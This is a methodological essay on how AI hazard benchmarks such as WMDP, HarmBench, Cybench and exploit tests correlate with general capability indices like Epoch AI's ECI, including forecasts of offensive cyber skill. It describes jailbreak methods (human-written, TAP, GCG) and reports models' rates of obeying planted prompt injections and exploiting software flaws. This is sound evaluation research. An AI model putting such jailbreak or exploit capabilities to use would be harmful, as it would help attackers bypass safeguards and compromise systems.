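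The choice of benchmarks mattered even though there were hundreds of them. Anthropic calls it the greatest uncertainty in the method, because a different reasonable selection could emphasize or play down the strengths of Mythos Preview. It kept the set its staff already tracked, and acknowledges that this is also a selection. Private benchmarks have a clear advantage for a hazard study because other developers can't train for them. But outsiders can't tell how many of them resemble the hazard test, so they can't judge how much of a correlation comes from overlap.

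### Several abilities instead of one

Ho and colleagues suggest giving each model more than one ability as a next step for their method. The usual extension replaces the single capability with a weighted sum:

expected score = σ(a₁ × ability 1 + a₂ × ability 2 + … − difficulty).

Each benchmark has its own weights a₁, a₂ and so on, which reflect how much its scores depend on each ability. A long hacking exercise might test mainly agentic skill, and a biology exam mainly scientific knowledge.

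One version of the ECI now has four such axes. The first consists mainly of abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, the second of science questions and hard mathematics, the third of long agentic tasks, and the fourth of older question-answering tests. This version also includes groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. People find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so describing both takes more than one axis.

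Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one, but they were harder to identify. Only about 6% of the possible scores were available, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. The researchers had to assume that experts do at least as well as ordinary people on every ability, and that a new release in a model family usually improves on the last. The runs then agreed on the axes, although four of the ten runs still placed the human groups quite differently on agentic tasks.

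Measuring abilities separately could show which skill a hazard score is related to, but it requires many more models. With twelve models and four abilities, a regression will fit the hazard scores fairly well by chance. Frontier models also have few or no results on the older question-answering tests, so their scores on the fourth ability depend almost entirely on the built-in assumptions.

### What a difference in ECI means

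According to Epoch AI, only the differences between ECI values are meaningful. The scale is linear in the sense that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. But equal ECI gains need not correspond to equal gains on other measures. When the index launched, for example, a 5-point rise meant roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon. On the WeirdML benchmark, a rise from 140 to 150 adds 20 percentage points to the expected score, and a rise from 164 to 174 adds 9.

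*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these equal intervals depend on Epoch AI's choice of a logistic S-curve. If three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on the same test, the S-curve makes the second gap in capability twice as large as the first, while a straight line would make it only 1.65 times as large. The benchmark data can't settle which is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with flat ends, and it fitted their data equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve).

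The formula also assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Benchmark design can also distort these distances, because designers aim new tests at tasks that are difficult for current models. If newer benchmarks cover a wider or narrower range of ability than older ones, they can stretch or compress parts of the scale, and this is hard to distinguish from a real change in the pace of progress.

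The objection is sound, but its practical effect on a hazard study is limited. A Spearman correlation is unaffected because it uses only ranks. For a Pearson correlation, the size of the effect can be bounded. In the same essay, ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with their own ranks. If hazard scores correlated at 0.90 with the ECI, replacing the ECI values with their ranks would give a correlation between 0.77 and 0.98. That is still strong, even though ranks discard the distances between scores. Residuals are more sensitive to those distances. An analyst who singles out a frontier model because it lies a few points above the line is relying on distances at the top of the scale, where the index has the fewest suitable tests.

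## The same hazard tests set against different indices

Two indices can rank models differently without changing what a hazard study finds, so a researcher has to compare the same hazard scores with more than one index to learn whether the choice matters. *Safetywashing* makes the most direct comparison, using PC-1 and training compute. Later studies mostly compare indices on tests that don't measure hazards, though the scores published with one of these studies allow a small direct comparison for hacking.

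### Weapons knowledge, PC-1 and compute

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models and 27 base models, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. They calculated PC-1 from 12 benchmarks of common sense, mathematics, reading and factual knowledge, separately for each group. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. They then calculated Spearman correlations between WMDP scores and PC-1, and between WMDP scores and compute for the 21 chat models with a compute figure. With the signs turned so that higher means more hazardous, the results were:

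| WMDP subject | PC-1 (26 chat models) | Compute (21 chat models) | PC-1 (27 base models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.908 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.884 |

For chat models, switching from PC-1 to compute changes the correlation by at most 0.036. WMDP's biology questions correlate more strongly with PC-1 than eight of the index's 12 benchmarks do, including MMLU, whose correlation is 0.832. Some of this correlation comes from similar questions in the index and the wide range of model sizes, but by this measure WMDP looks like an ordinary capability test.

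A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected such a figure. The usual method converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. The analyst goes 1.96 standard errors to either side and converts the two ends back. For biology and PC-1, z is 1.354 and the standard error is 1/√23, or 0.209. The interval for z runs from 0.945 to 1.763, which gives correlations from 0.74 to 0.94. For compute, with 21 models, the interval is 0.79 to 0.96. The data cannot show which index is more closely linked to hazardous biology.

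Overlapping intervals don't quite prove that chance could explain the difference, because both correlations use largely the same models and so share much of their error. A paired test accounts for that, but it needs the correlation between the two indices. Among base models, PC-1 and compute correlate at 0.965. If they correlate as strongly among the chat models, and if biology's correlation with PC-1 would be the same on the 21 models with known compute, a standard paired test gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the difference is still well within what chance would produce.

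Such close agreement between the indices also limits what this comparison can show. Among base models, biology hazard scores correlate with PC-1 at 0.925. Given a correlation of 0.965 between PC-1 and compute, the biology scores must correlate with compute at between 0.79 and 0.99, so the choice of index could hardly have made a large difference. The choice could matter more among recent frontier models, where compute can put two models in the wrong order, as with Grok 4 and GPT-5.

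The intervals are also too narrow. The formula is for Pearson correlations, and adjusting it for rank correlations widens the PC-1 interval for biology to about 0.70 to 0.95. The formula also treats every model as independent evidence, but the 26 chat models come from only eight developers, and eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen1.5.

Dependence among models from the same developer can make a correlation much less certain. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a correlation of 0.72 between two tests of harmful compliance across 19 models, after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores. The usual formula would give a confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.89. When they resampled whole developers instead of single models, the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

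Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models, partly because they could not obtain the word probabilities that some benchmarks require. In an appendix, they added GPT-4o to a version of PC-1 built from ten benchmarks, and it scored clearly above every open model. Their correlations therefore describe the open models of early 2024 rather than that year's frontier models.

### Complying with harmful requests

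WMDP tests what a model knows. HarmBench, a set of 410 requests for help with illegal or harmful acts, tests whether the model will comply. Ren and colleagues used it with three kinds of jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past a model's training to refuse. People wrote the first kind. In the second, called TAP, another AI model writes and refines the prompts. In the third, GCG, a search procedure finds a string of characters to add to the request. With the signs turned so that higher means more compliance, the correlations were:

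| Jailbreak | PC-1 (26 chat models) | Compute (21 chat models) | PC-1 (27 base models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.314 | 0.152 | 0.792 |
| TAP | 0.428 | 0.225 | 0.787 |
| GCG | 0.284 | 0.092 | 0.615 |

For chat models, the correlations with compute are 0.16 to 0.20 lower than those with PC-1, which makes them roughly half as large or less. For the three WMDP subjects, two measures of human preference and three older tests of robustness to tricky or altered text, the correlations with the two indices differ by at most 0.05.

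This looks like an effect of the index, but the two columns cover different models. Five chat models have no compute figures and appear only in the PC-1 column. If PC-1 and compute correlate at 0.965 among chat models too, then TAP's correlation of 0.428 with PC-1 means its correlation with compute must be between 0.18 and 0.65. The reported 0.225 is near the bottom of that range. Either the two indices agree less closely among chat models, or the five missing models explain part of the gap. Recalculating the PC-1 correlations on the 21 models with compute figures would settle which. The estimates are also very imprecise, with intervals for TAP of 0.05 to 0.70 using PC-1 and −0.23 to 0.60 using compute.

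The type of model affects the correlation much more than the choice of index does. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation with PC-1 is 0.79 among base models and 0.31 among chat models. Base models have had little or no training to refuse, so their success at a harmful task depends mainly on whether they can do it. Developers train chat models to refuse, some more thoroughly than others, which weakens the correlation with capability.

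AgentHarm scores also reflect a mixture of skill and willingness. The test gives a model tools and harmful tasks with several steps, and scores the share of each task that the model completes. Wang and colleagues list AgentHarm and GPQA scores for 18 models. The Spearman correlation between harmful completion and GPQA, calculated from those scores, is −0.11 (interval −0.55 to 0.38). Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, completed the least, but o3-mini, the strongest on GPQA, completed the fourth least. Two Mistral models with modest GPQA scores completed the most. No general capability index is likely to predict such scores well, because much of the variation comes from how each developer trained its models to refuse.

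CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests that Ren and colleagues also compared with PC-1, shows how much the hazard test itself can matter. These are four of its five parts, again with the signs reversed:

| Part | What a higher score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | writes more insecure code | 0.858 | 0.489 |
| Exploit | finds more vulnerabilities | 0.503 | 0.375 |
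| Prompt injection | obeys more planted instructions | 0.186 | 0.168 |
| MITRE | helps more with cyberattacks | −0.404 | 0.196 |

The sign for Exploit is uncertain. Ren and colleagues generally score tests so that higher means safer, but they describe the Exploit score as a vulnerability detection rate, which would be higher for a more hazardous model. If they did not reverse the score, both Exploit figures should be negative.

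Capability correlates most strongly with results on the insecure code test, but insecure code mainly endangers the people who use it and doesn't show that a model can attack anyone. Among chat models, capability correlates negatively with helping with cyberattacks, probably because the more capable models had better refusal training. A researcher could report a "cybersecurity" correlation anywhere from −0.40 to 0.86 with the same capability index, depending on which of these tests they chose.

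### One exam in place of another

Wang and colleagues also compared two single-benchmark indices, MMLU and GPQA. The test was R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and says whether each record is unsafe. This measures the ability to recognize danger and is not a hazard test, but the design is useful because the researchers ran both exams themselves under one protocol. For 20 models, the Spearman correlations were:

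| R-Judge measure | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (the average for safe and unsafe records) | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| F1 (combines missed dangers and false alarms) | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Specificity (share of safe records judged safe) | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Replacing MMLU with GPQA lowers the correlation for balanced accuracy by 0.22, about six times the largest difference between using PC-1 and using compute for WMDP. Noise in GPQA explains little of this drop. The models' reported GPQA scores have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so sampling error from 198 questions should lower a correlation by only about 3%. The drop also doesn't depend on any one developer. When Wang and colleagues left out each developer in turn, the correlation stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 for MMLU and between 0.42 and 0.67 for GPQA. With 20 models, though, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 0.39 to 0.88 for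 MMLU and 0.06 to 0.77 for GPQA.

Their earlier results show why small samples call for caution. Specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 in the first nine models they tested, but at only 0.16 in all 20. The usual 95% confidence interval for nine models would have been 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes 0.16. A confidence interval allows for chance in a random sample, but models aren't chosen at random, and the next ones tested may come from different developers or have been trained differently.

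An apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and safety on AgentHarm disappeared in the same way, with the correlation going from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A hazard study with seven models could easily find a difference that large between two indices when none exists.

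### Which index predicts best

Researchers can also compare indices by how well each one predicts later models' test scores. Pimpale and colleagues did this with 38 models and six general benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, hard mathematics problems, and three tests of reasoning and following instructions. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then fitted an S-curve to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and so on. When calculating PC-1, they left out the benchmark they were predicting so that the index did not include the scores being predicted.

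For existing models, PC-1 had the smallest typical error, followed by Elo, compute and release date. None of the six benchmarks is a hazard test, so this ranking applies to hazard tests only if their scores behave like ordinary benchmark scores. WMDP scores appear to, but scores on tests that models can refuse do not.

The ranking changes when the aim is to forecast frontier models that don't exist yet. An analyst then has to start from something predictable, such as a future date or a planned amount of compute. The typical errors for frontier models, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

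| Starting point | Directly to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

The two best forecasts start from release date, even though it is the worst of the four measures of an existing model. Elo is a good measure, but predicting it from compute gave the worst forecast. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the forecast errors are based on very few frontier models and are probably noisy.

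They also published Cybench scores for 16 models, which they tested themselves with one simple set of tools. Thirteen of these models have an Elo rating, a release date and a score on SWE-bench Verified. From their data, one can calculate how the same hacking scores correlate with three different indices:

| Index | Spearman correlation with Cybench (13 models) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
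| SWE-bench Verified | 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| Elo | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Release date | 0.68 | 0.20 to 0.90 |

The order makes sense because hacking exercises involve a lot of programming, and Pimpale and colleagues ran both tests with the same tools, so a model that handled the tools badly would do poorly on both. Release date does worst partly because Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same day, and they solved different numbers of exercises (one, two and three). But the intervals overlap widely, and the scores are coarse, since ten of the 13 models solved five or fewer of the 40 exercises.

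The other three models also have release dates, and including them lowers the correlation with release date from 0.68 to 0.44. That drop is larger than the one from replacing Elo with release date on the same 13 models. If a study uses every model available for each index, a difference in coverage may therefore look like a difference between indices.

### The Cybench forecast and what happened

Pimpale and colleagues used Elo to forecast Cybench scores. Elo covered more frontier models than PC-1. They predicted future Elo ratings from release dates, then Cybench scores from Elo. For January 2026, they forecast scores of 55% with simple tools and 66% with the best public ones. They expected the score with the best tools to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

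Progress was faster than forecast. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved an average of 82% of the exercises at the first attempt, in a test that used 39 of the 40. Counting the missing exercise as a failure would lower the score to 80%, still 14 points above the higher forecast and two months before the forecast date. This method's typical backtest error was 9.5 points, so the miss was large but not extraordinary.

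The lower forecast looks accurate when compared with the public leaderboard. TakeoverBench's *Cyber-offense*, a tracker that copies the leaderboard, shows a top score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, which matches that forecast exactly. However, the tracker had not been updated for six months and had no score for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic itself reported 60% for Sonnet 4.5. An analyst could judge the forecast accurate or far too low depending on which scores they used, and would learn little about Elo either way.

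The 90% mark is harder to date because Anthropic later ran fewer exercises. On 35 exercises from the test by Zhang and colleagues, Opus 4.5 scored 89% and Opus 4.6 scored 100%. Opus 4.5's rise from 82% to 89% suggests that the four exercises Anthropic dropped from its earlier runs were hard ones that the model had solved only about a fifth of the time. If Opus 4.6 failed all five exercises missing from the full set of 40, it would score 87.5%. Anthropic published these figures with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so models had reached roughly 90% by the early end of the forecast interval, at least eight months before the central estimate.

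Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen. They fitted their curves mostly to models that improved through larger pre-training, before developers learned to train models to reason at length. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute revised its own estimates in the same direction. In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons on cybersecurity tasks doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

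Another weakness was that they had to estimate the steep middle of the S-curve from models near the bottom, because the best Cybench score in their own tests was 20%. Ho and colleagues note that forecasting is especially difficult before scores on a benchmark reach that steep section.

Both problems would also have affected a forecast through PC-1, which would have used trends from before the acceleration and the same low Cybench scores. To test Elo itself, someone could enter Opus 4.5's actual Elo rating into the fitted curve. If the curve gave about 80%, the link between Elo and hacking skill would have held, and the error would have come from predicting Elo from dates.

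### Predicting time horizons

Ho and colleagues compared their composite, the forerunner of the current ECI, with single benchmarks as predictors of time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mostly on software tasks. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using a random sample of about 60% of the models, then calculated R² on the remaining 40%.

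| Predictor | R² on held-back models |
|---|---|
| Composite | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond (logit) | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified, LiveBench | negative |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |

For the other 20 benchmarks in the composite, fewer than five models also had a time horizon, too few to analyze.

The fitted line was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

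The fit predicts a horizon of about 4 minutes for the original GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, with 2.65. An error of 0.1 units in capability, or about 2.4 ECI points, changes the predicted horizon by about 45%. The fit can therefore have a high R² for the logarithm of the horizon and still give horizons that are wrong by a factor of two.

FrontierMath appears to predict time horizon much better than the composite does, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. A 60/40 split leaves about six models to fit the line and four to test it. Four pairs of unrelated numbers will have a correlation beyond ±0.9 about one time in ten. Ten models can also be split this way in 210 ways, and a different split could have given a much lower R².

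The FrontierMath result is also the best of 18, and the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck. Six of the single benchmarks beat the composite, but each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the composite. Ho and colleagues say that very high correlations are much easier to get with so little data. A fair comparison would test the composite on the same ten models as FrontierMath.

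The composite's R² of 0.85 is also uncertain because the composite covered about 26 models, which left about ten to test the line on. If R² is treated as a squared correlation, the interval for 0.85 on ten models is roughly 0.49 to 0.96, and GPQA Diamond's 0.75 falls well within it. The better argument for the composite is that it outperformed two-thirds of the single benchmarks while covering about twice as many models as the benchmarks that beat it.

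SWE-bench Verified's failure is surprising because it tests software work, as most of METR's tasks do, and because it correlated well with Cybench in the data from Pimpale and colleagues. The small number of models may be one reason. Another may be differences in how testers ran the models. Pimpale and colleagues used one set of tools for every model, whereas many of the scores that Ho and colleagues collected came from outside testers with different tools.

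A time horizon is only an indirect measure of hazard. A model that can work alone for hours is more useful to attackers and to everyone else, and METR's measure doesn't test whether the model can break into a system or help make a pathogen. METR's mix of tasks also favors some developers. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude do better on software than their general ECI predicts, and worse on mathematics. A mathematics test such as FrontierMath would therefore tend to predict horizons that are too short for Claude models, which is another reason to doubt that FrontierMath's R² would stay at 0.97 with more models. The UK institute's cybersecurity horizons are closer to a hazard score.

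### Composites in 2026

The ECI has made it easier to compare hazard scores with a composite index, but researchers still need to try more than one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) did so for a different question, using differences in ECI to study whether academic papers test out-of-date models. When it replaced the ECI with Artificial Analysis's index, the results for two of its hypotheses kept the same sign, but the second index was available for only 55% of the 18,574 papers. Switching indices is also much less likely to change the sign of a result than the size of a correlation.

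For hacking, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* compares a model's Cyber ECI with its general ECI. The Cyber ECI uses 34 cybersecurity benchmarks that are not in the general index, which contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Unlike Cybench, a combined hazard score can still separate the best models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 seemed to match Claude Mythos Preview on several nearly saturated tests, but newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed a large gap. On the Cyber ECI, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (90% interval 1 to 5 months), and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead.

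The two scales are not fully independent, because Epoch AI fits the general and cybersecurity benchmarks together to set the difficulty and slope of every test, then calculates each model's Cyber ECI from its cybersecurity scores alone. If only a few models have taken a hacking test, the joint fit sets the test's difficulty partly to match those models' scores on other tests. This probably pulls the Cyber ECI toward general capability and strengthens the correlation between them.

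The method also makes both scales rise at the same overall pace, so comparing them cannot show whether hacking skill has grown faster than general capability over several years. It can still show that one model is unusually good at hacking for its general ability, or that a developer's models have moved from below the general trend to above it. Some models, including an early version of Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but too few general results for the other index, so a correlation between the two would leave them out.

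## When hazard-related benchmarks feed the index

If a general index contains a hazard test, or tests very similar to it, the index and the hazard score will correlate partly because they measure some of the same things. The overlap can come from a shared test, subject or skill.

Overlap is easiest to spot when the same benchmark is used both as the hazard score and as part of the capability index. Ho and colleagues included Cybench among the 38 benchmarks in their index, so a study that compares Cybench scores with that index is partly comparing the scores with themselves.

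Overlap in subject matter between a capability index and a hazard benchmark is less obvious. MMLU has sections on virology and computer security, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, tests knowledge close to that in a biology hazard test. The overlap can be small, since virology and computer security are only two of MMLU's 57 subjects. When Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, its scores on those two subjects dropped sharply, but its overall MMLU score fell only slightly. MMLU's other sections on biology and medicine overlap more loosely with biology hazard tests.

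Coding and hacking require some of the same skills, and at least six of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, including SWE-bench Verified and Aider polyglot, require a model to write code. Some tests are hard to classify. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026, points out that Terminal-Bench 2.0, usually considered a general test of AI agents, includes cybersecurity tasks among many others.

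If hacking depends on programming, and programming is part of general ability, then the link that programming creates between hacking and general ability is real. But a researcher who reports that hacking skill rises with general capability may have found only that it rises with programming skill.

### Including the hazard test itself

Suppose an index is the plain average of k standardized tests. The tests correlate with one another at r, and each correlates with the hazard test at s. The correlation between the hazard test and the index is

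ks / √(k + k(k − 1)r).

If the analyst adds the hazard test to the average, the correlation becomes

(ks + 1) / √(k + k(k − 1)r + 2ks + 1).

The extra 1 on top is the hazard test's correlation with itself. With r at 0.7 and s at 0.3, the results are:

| General tests in the index | Correlation without the hazard test | Correlation with it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

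Adding the hazard test to an index of four general tests raises the R² between hazard scores and the index from 0.12 to 0.31, even though the models are the same. R² hardly changes when the index already has 39 general tests.

The distortion is largest when the real link is weak. If the hazard test correlated at 0.7 with each of the four general tests, adding it to the index would raise the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.87. If it had no relation to them, adding it would raise the correlation from 0 to 0.27. Overlap therefore most affects studies that try to show that a hazard is independent of capability.

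PC-1 reduces the problem somewhat because it gives less weight to a test that correlates poorly with the others. In the four-test example, when the index includes the hazard test, the correlation between the index and the hazard score is 0.46 for PC-1 and 0.55 for the plain average.

For a composite such as the ECI, the number of benchmarks each model has been scored on matters more than the number in the index. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, or about seven per model. If one of a model's seven scores is from Cybench, the index behaves for that model more like the six-test row of the table, even though it includes 38 benchmarks. Models with a Cybench score may have more results than average, which would reduce the effect.

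Real scores show the same pattern. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a table of seven models' results on eight tests. Two are hacking tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench. The others are SWE-bench Verified, three tests of knowledge and science, and two of mathematics. Averaging the standardized scores gives a simple index, whose correlation with Cybench depends on which tests it includes:

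| Tests in the average | Pearson correlation with Cybench |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0.79 |
| All except Cybench | 0.72 |
| All except Cybench and CVE-Bench | 0.67 |
| All except those two and SWE-bench Verified | 0.62 |

The first drop was inevitable because adding a test to an average can only strengthen the average's correlation with that test. The later drops depend on these particular models. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.67 correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.95.

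### Subject mix in a long index

In an index of 39 tests, the subjects the tests cover can matter much more than whether the hazard test is included. Suppose the index excludes a hacking test, but some of its 39 tests are coding tests, which correlate at 0.5 with the hacking test and at 0.8 with one another. All other correlations are as before.

| Coding tests among the 39 | Correlation with the hacking test |
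|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.47 |
| 39 | 0.56 |

Adding six coding tests to the index raises the correlation slightly more than adding the hacking test itself would, and adding twenty raises it about four times as much. An analyst with a short list of benchmarks should therefore first check whether it includes the hazard test itself, while an analyst with a long list should first check its mix of subjects.

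The mix is also harder to check. Anyone can search a list of components for "Cybench", but deciding how far WeirdML or Terminal-Bench overlaps with hacking requires judgment. If the ECI's benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues suspect of their own set, the index may instead understate how closely hacking skill tracks the abilities that developers work on.

### Recomputing the index without the overlap

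The remedy is to recalculate the index without the hazard test, and then without its whole domain. For a plain average, the analyst drops the relevant scores. For PC-1, they delete the columns and repeat the whole analysis, because every loading may change. For the ECI, they delete the scores and refit the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. This is easy because Ho and colleagues published their code and the fit takes a few seconds.

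Every version of the index should include the same models. Deleting benchmarks may leave some models with fewer than the four scores required for an ECI, and losing those models may itself change the correlation.

How much to remove from the index depends on the claim being tested. Removing only the hazard benchmark prevents it from being directly compared with itself. Removing every benchmark in its domain tests whether the hazard score tracks ability in other fields. If a hacking score still correlates strongly with an index that has no cybersecurity or coding tests, the link to capability is probably broad.

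If the correlation falls, the reason is less clear. The overlap may have inflated the original correlation, or the new index may be missing a real part of general ability, or it may be noisier because it has fewer tests. To check for noise, the analyst can instead remove the same number of unrelated tests and see whether the correlation falls as far. In CAISI's data, removing the coding test SWE-bench Verified from the six tests that don't involve hacking lowers the correlation with Cybench from 0.67 to 0.62, but removing the mathematics test OTIS-AIME instead lowers it to 0.61. The drop after removing the coding test is therefore no evidence that coding in particular had inflated the correlation.

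Epoch AI also has an online tool that lets users build their own version of the ECI, so they can leave out a domain without writing code. Epoch AI's standard method for domain-specific versions keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the fit to all the data. If the custom versions work the same way, the excluded benchmarks still have some influence on the scores, which a full refit without them would remove.

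One benchmark can noticeably change a model's position. *How good is Mythos?* used public scores and Epoch AI's code to estimate an ECI of 160.35 for Claude Mythos Preview, about one month ahead of the general trend. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer coding test, SWE-bench Pro, and adding a few other benchmarks raised the estimate to 161.5, two months ahead of the trend. Without SWE-bench Pro, this second estimate would be 0.9 points lower.

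### How Epoch AI builds the Cyber ECI

Epoch AI calculates the Cyber ECI in four steps.

1. Add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general set.
2. Fit all the benchmarks together, using the older least-squares method, to estimate the difficulty and slope of each.
3. Hold the difficulties and slopes fixed, and estimate each model's capability again from its cybersecurity scores alone.
4. Repeat the calculation 2,000 times to get a 90% interval, using 200 sets of difficulties and slopes and, for each set, 10 random resamples of the model's cybersecurity results.

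Suppose two hacking tests have difficulties of 150 and 160, both with a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on the first and 50% on the second has a Cyber ECI of about 160, because the formula predicts both scores for a capability of 160. If its general ECI is 155, the model is 5 points better at hacking than expected from its overall ability.

The June 2026 analysis of Mythos Preview described about fifteen benchmarks, but counting their parts separately gives 34. Epoch AI's appendix to that analysis lists 15 suites: 11 single tests, one suite with four difficulty levels, one with two simulated networks, one with two versions, and one with 15 simulated networks from OpenAI.

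Fifteen of the 34 benchmarks are OpenAI's simulated networks, for which Epoch AI takes the results from OpenAI's system cards. For each network, OpenAI reports only whether a model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Treating the networks as separate benchmarks gives the suite more weight than a single average score would. The suite affects the scores of OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, so a comparison between the two companies rests partly on different tests.

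Epoch AI also has to decide what a perfect score is. ExploitGym contains 898 known software flaws, but its designers estimate that attackers could use only 60–70% of them to run their own code. Epoch AI therefore sets the maximum at 65%. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws, which is 17% of the total but 27% of that maximum. Epoch AI found that its results were not sensitive to this choice as long as the maximum was at least 50%.

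Epoch AI compares the Cyber ECI with the published general ECI, not with capability estimates from the joint fit. This keeps nearly all the hacking scores out of the general index, but that index still includes the coding tests.

### Why the Cyber ECI cannot compare rates of growth

The joint fit places the hacking tests on a scale set largely by general benchmarks. Suppose an older model has a general capability of 130 and scores 50% on one hacking test, while a newer model has a general capability of 150 and scores 50% on a harder one. In the ECI formula, a score of 50% means capability equals difficulty, so the fit assigns the two tests difficulties of about 130 and 150. When Epoch AI then estimates capability from hacking scores alone, it again gets about 130 and 150 for the two models.

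Suppose that hacking skill had grown twice as fast as general ability. Scores on each hacking test would rise from low to high over half as many points of general capability. The fit would give the tests steeper slopes, but the two models would still be about 20 points apart on the Cyber ECI. An analyst could not identify the faster growth from the slopes, because a test's slope can also be steep when its tasks are about equally hard.

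A model that departs from the usual pattern still stands out. If most models with a general ECI of 150 score 50% on the harder test and one scores 90%, that model's Cyber ECI will be well above its general ECI.

Comparing growth rates requires a unit that doesn't come from the models, such as the time a task takes a skilled human. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses this unit for its cybersecurity time horizons. One could compare their doubling time with that of time horizons for other kinds of work, although a difference might still partly reflect which tasks were chosen.

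### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Two analyses of how far the model was ahead of the earlier trend produced very different results.

| Analysis | Tests | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | Cyber ECI | about 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13) | 2–3 months (1 to 5) |
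| *How good is Mythos?*, May 2026 | UK AISI's tests and Microsoft's CTI-REALM and CyberGym | 0.75 months | 1.36 months |

*How good is Mythos?* fitted a trend to the record scores set on each test before Mythos Preview and pooled the leads across tests. The 90th percentile of its estimate for Mythos Preview's lead was 2.6 months, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. For GPT-5.5, the 90th percentile was 4.8 months, so the two analyses are compatible on that model.

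Part of the disagreement comes from which version was tested. Some of the first outside results were for an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. When *How good is Mythos?* came out, no model had completed Cooling Tower, the harder of UK AISI's two simulated networks. The April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

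*How good is Mythos?* presents CyberGym as its strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated. Some of CyberGym's descriptions of flaws are too vague, and its instructions don't make clear that a crash caused by a different flaw won't count. If these problems limit the highest achievable score to 85%, the gap between the two models is 0.54 logits, compared with 0.09 if the limit is 100%, and CyberGym cannot rule out a large difference in skill.

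Newer tests left more room for higher scores. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on three of them. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of them to run arbitrary code, and no other model did so for any of the flaws with the same tools. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of the intended flaws in two hours, less than a tenth of Mythos Preview's total. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's designers checked the results.

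The third test, SCONE-bench, is weaker evidence. In it, models try to steal simulated funds by exploiting smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency. For its Cyber ECI, Epoch AI gave Mythos Preview a score of 100% on this test, citing a statement that the model had exploited every flaw tested. But Cheng and colleagues used a new set of only 12 contracts, while Epoch AI describes the benchmark as having 405 and took most of the other models' scores from an earlier chart. Epoch AI therefore appears to have compared results on two different sets of contracts. A perfect score on 12 contracts is also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

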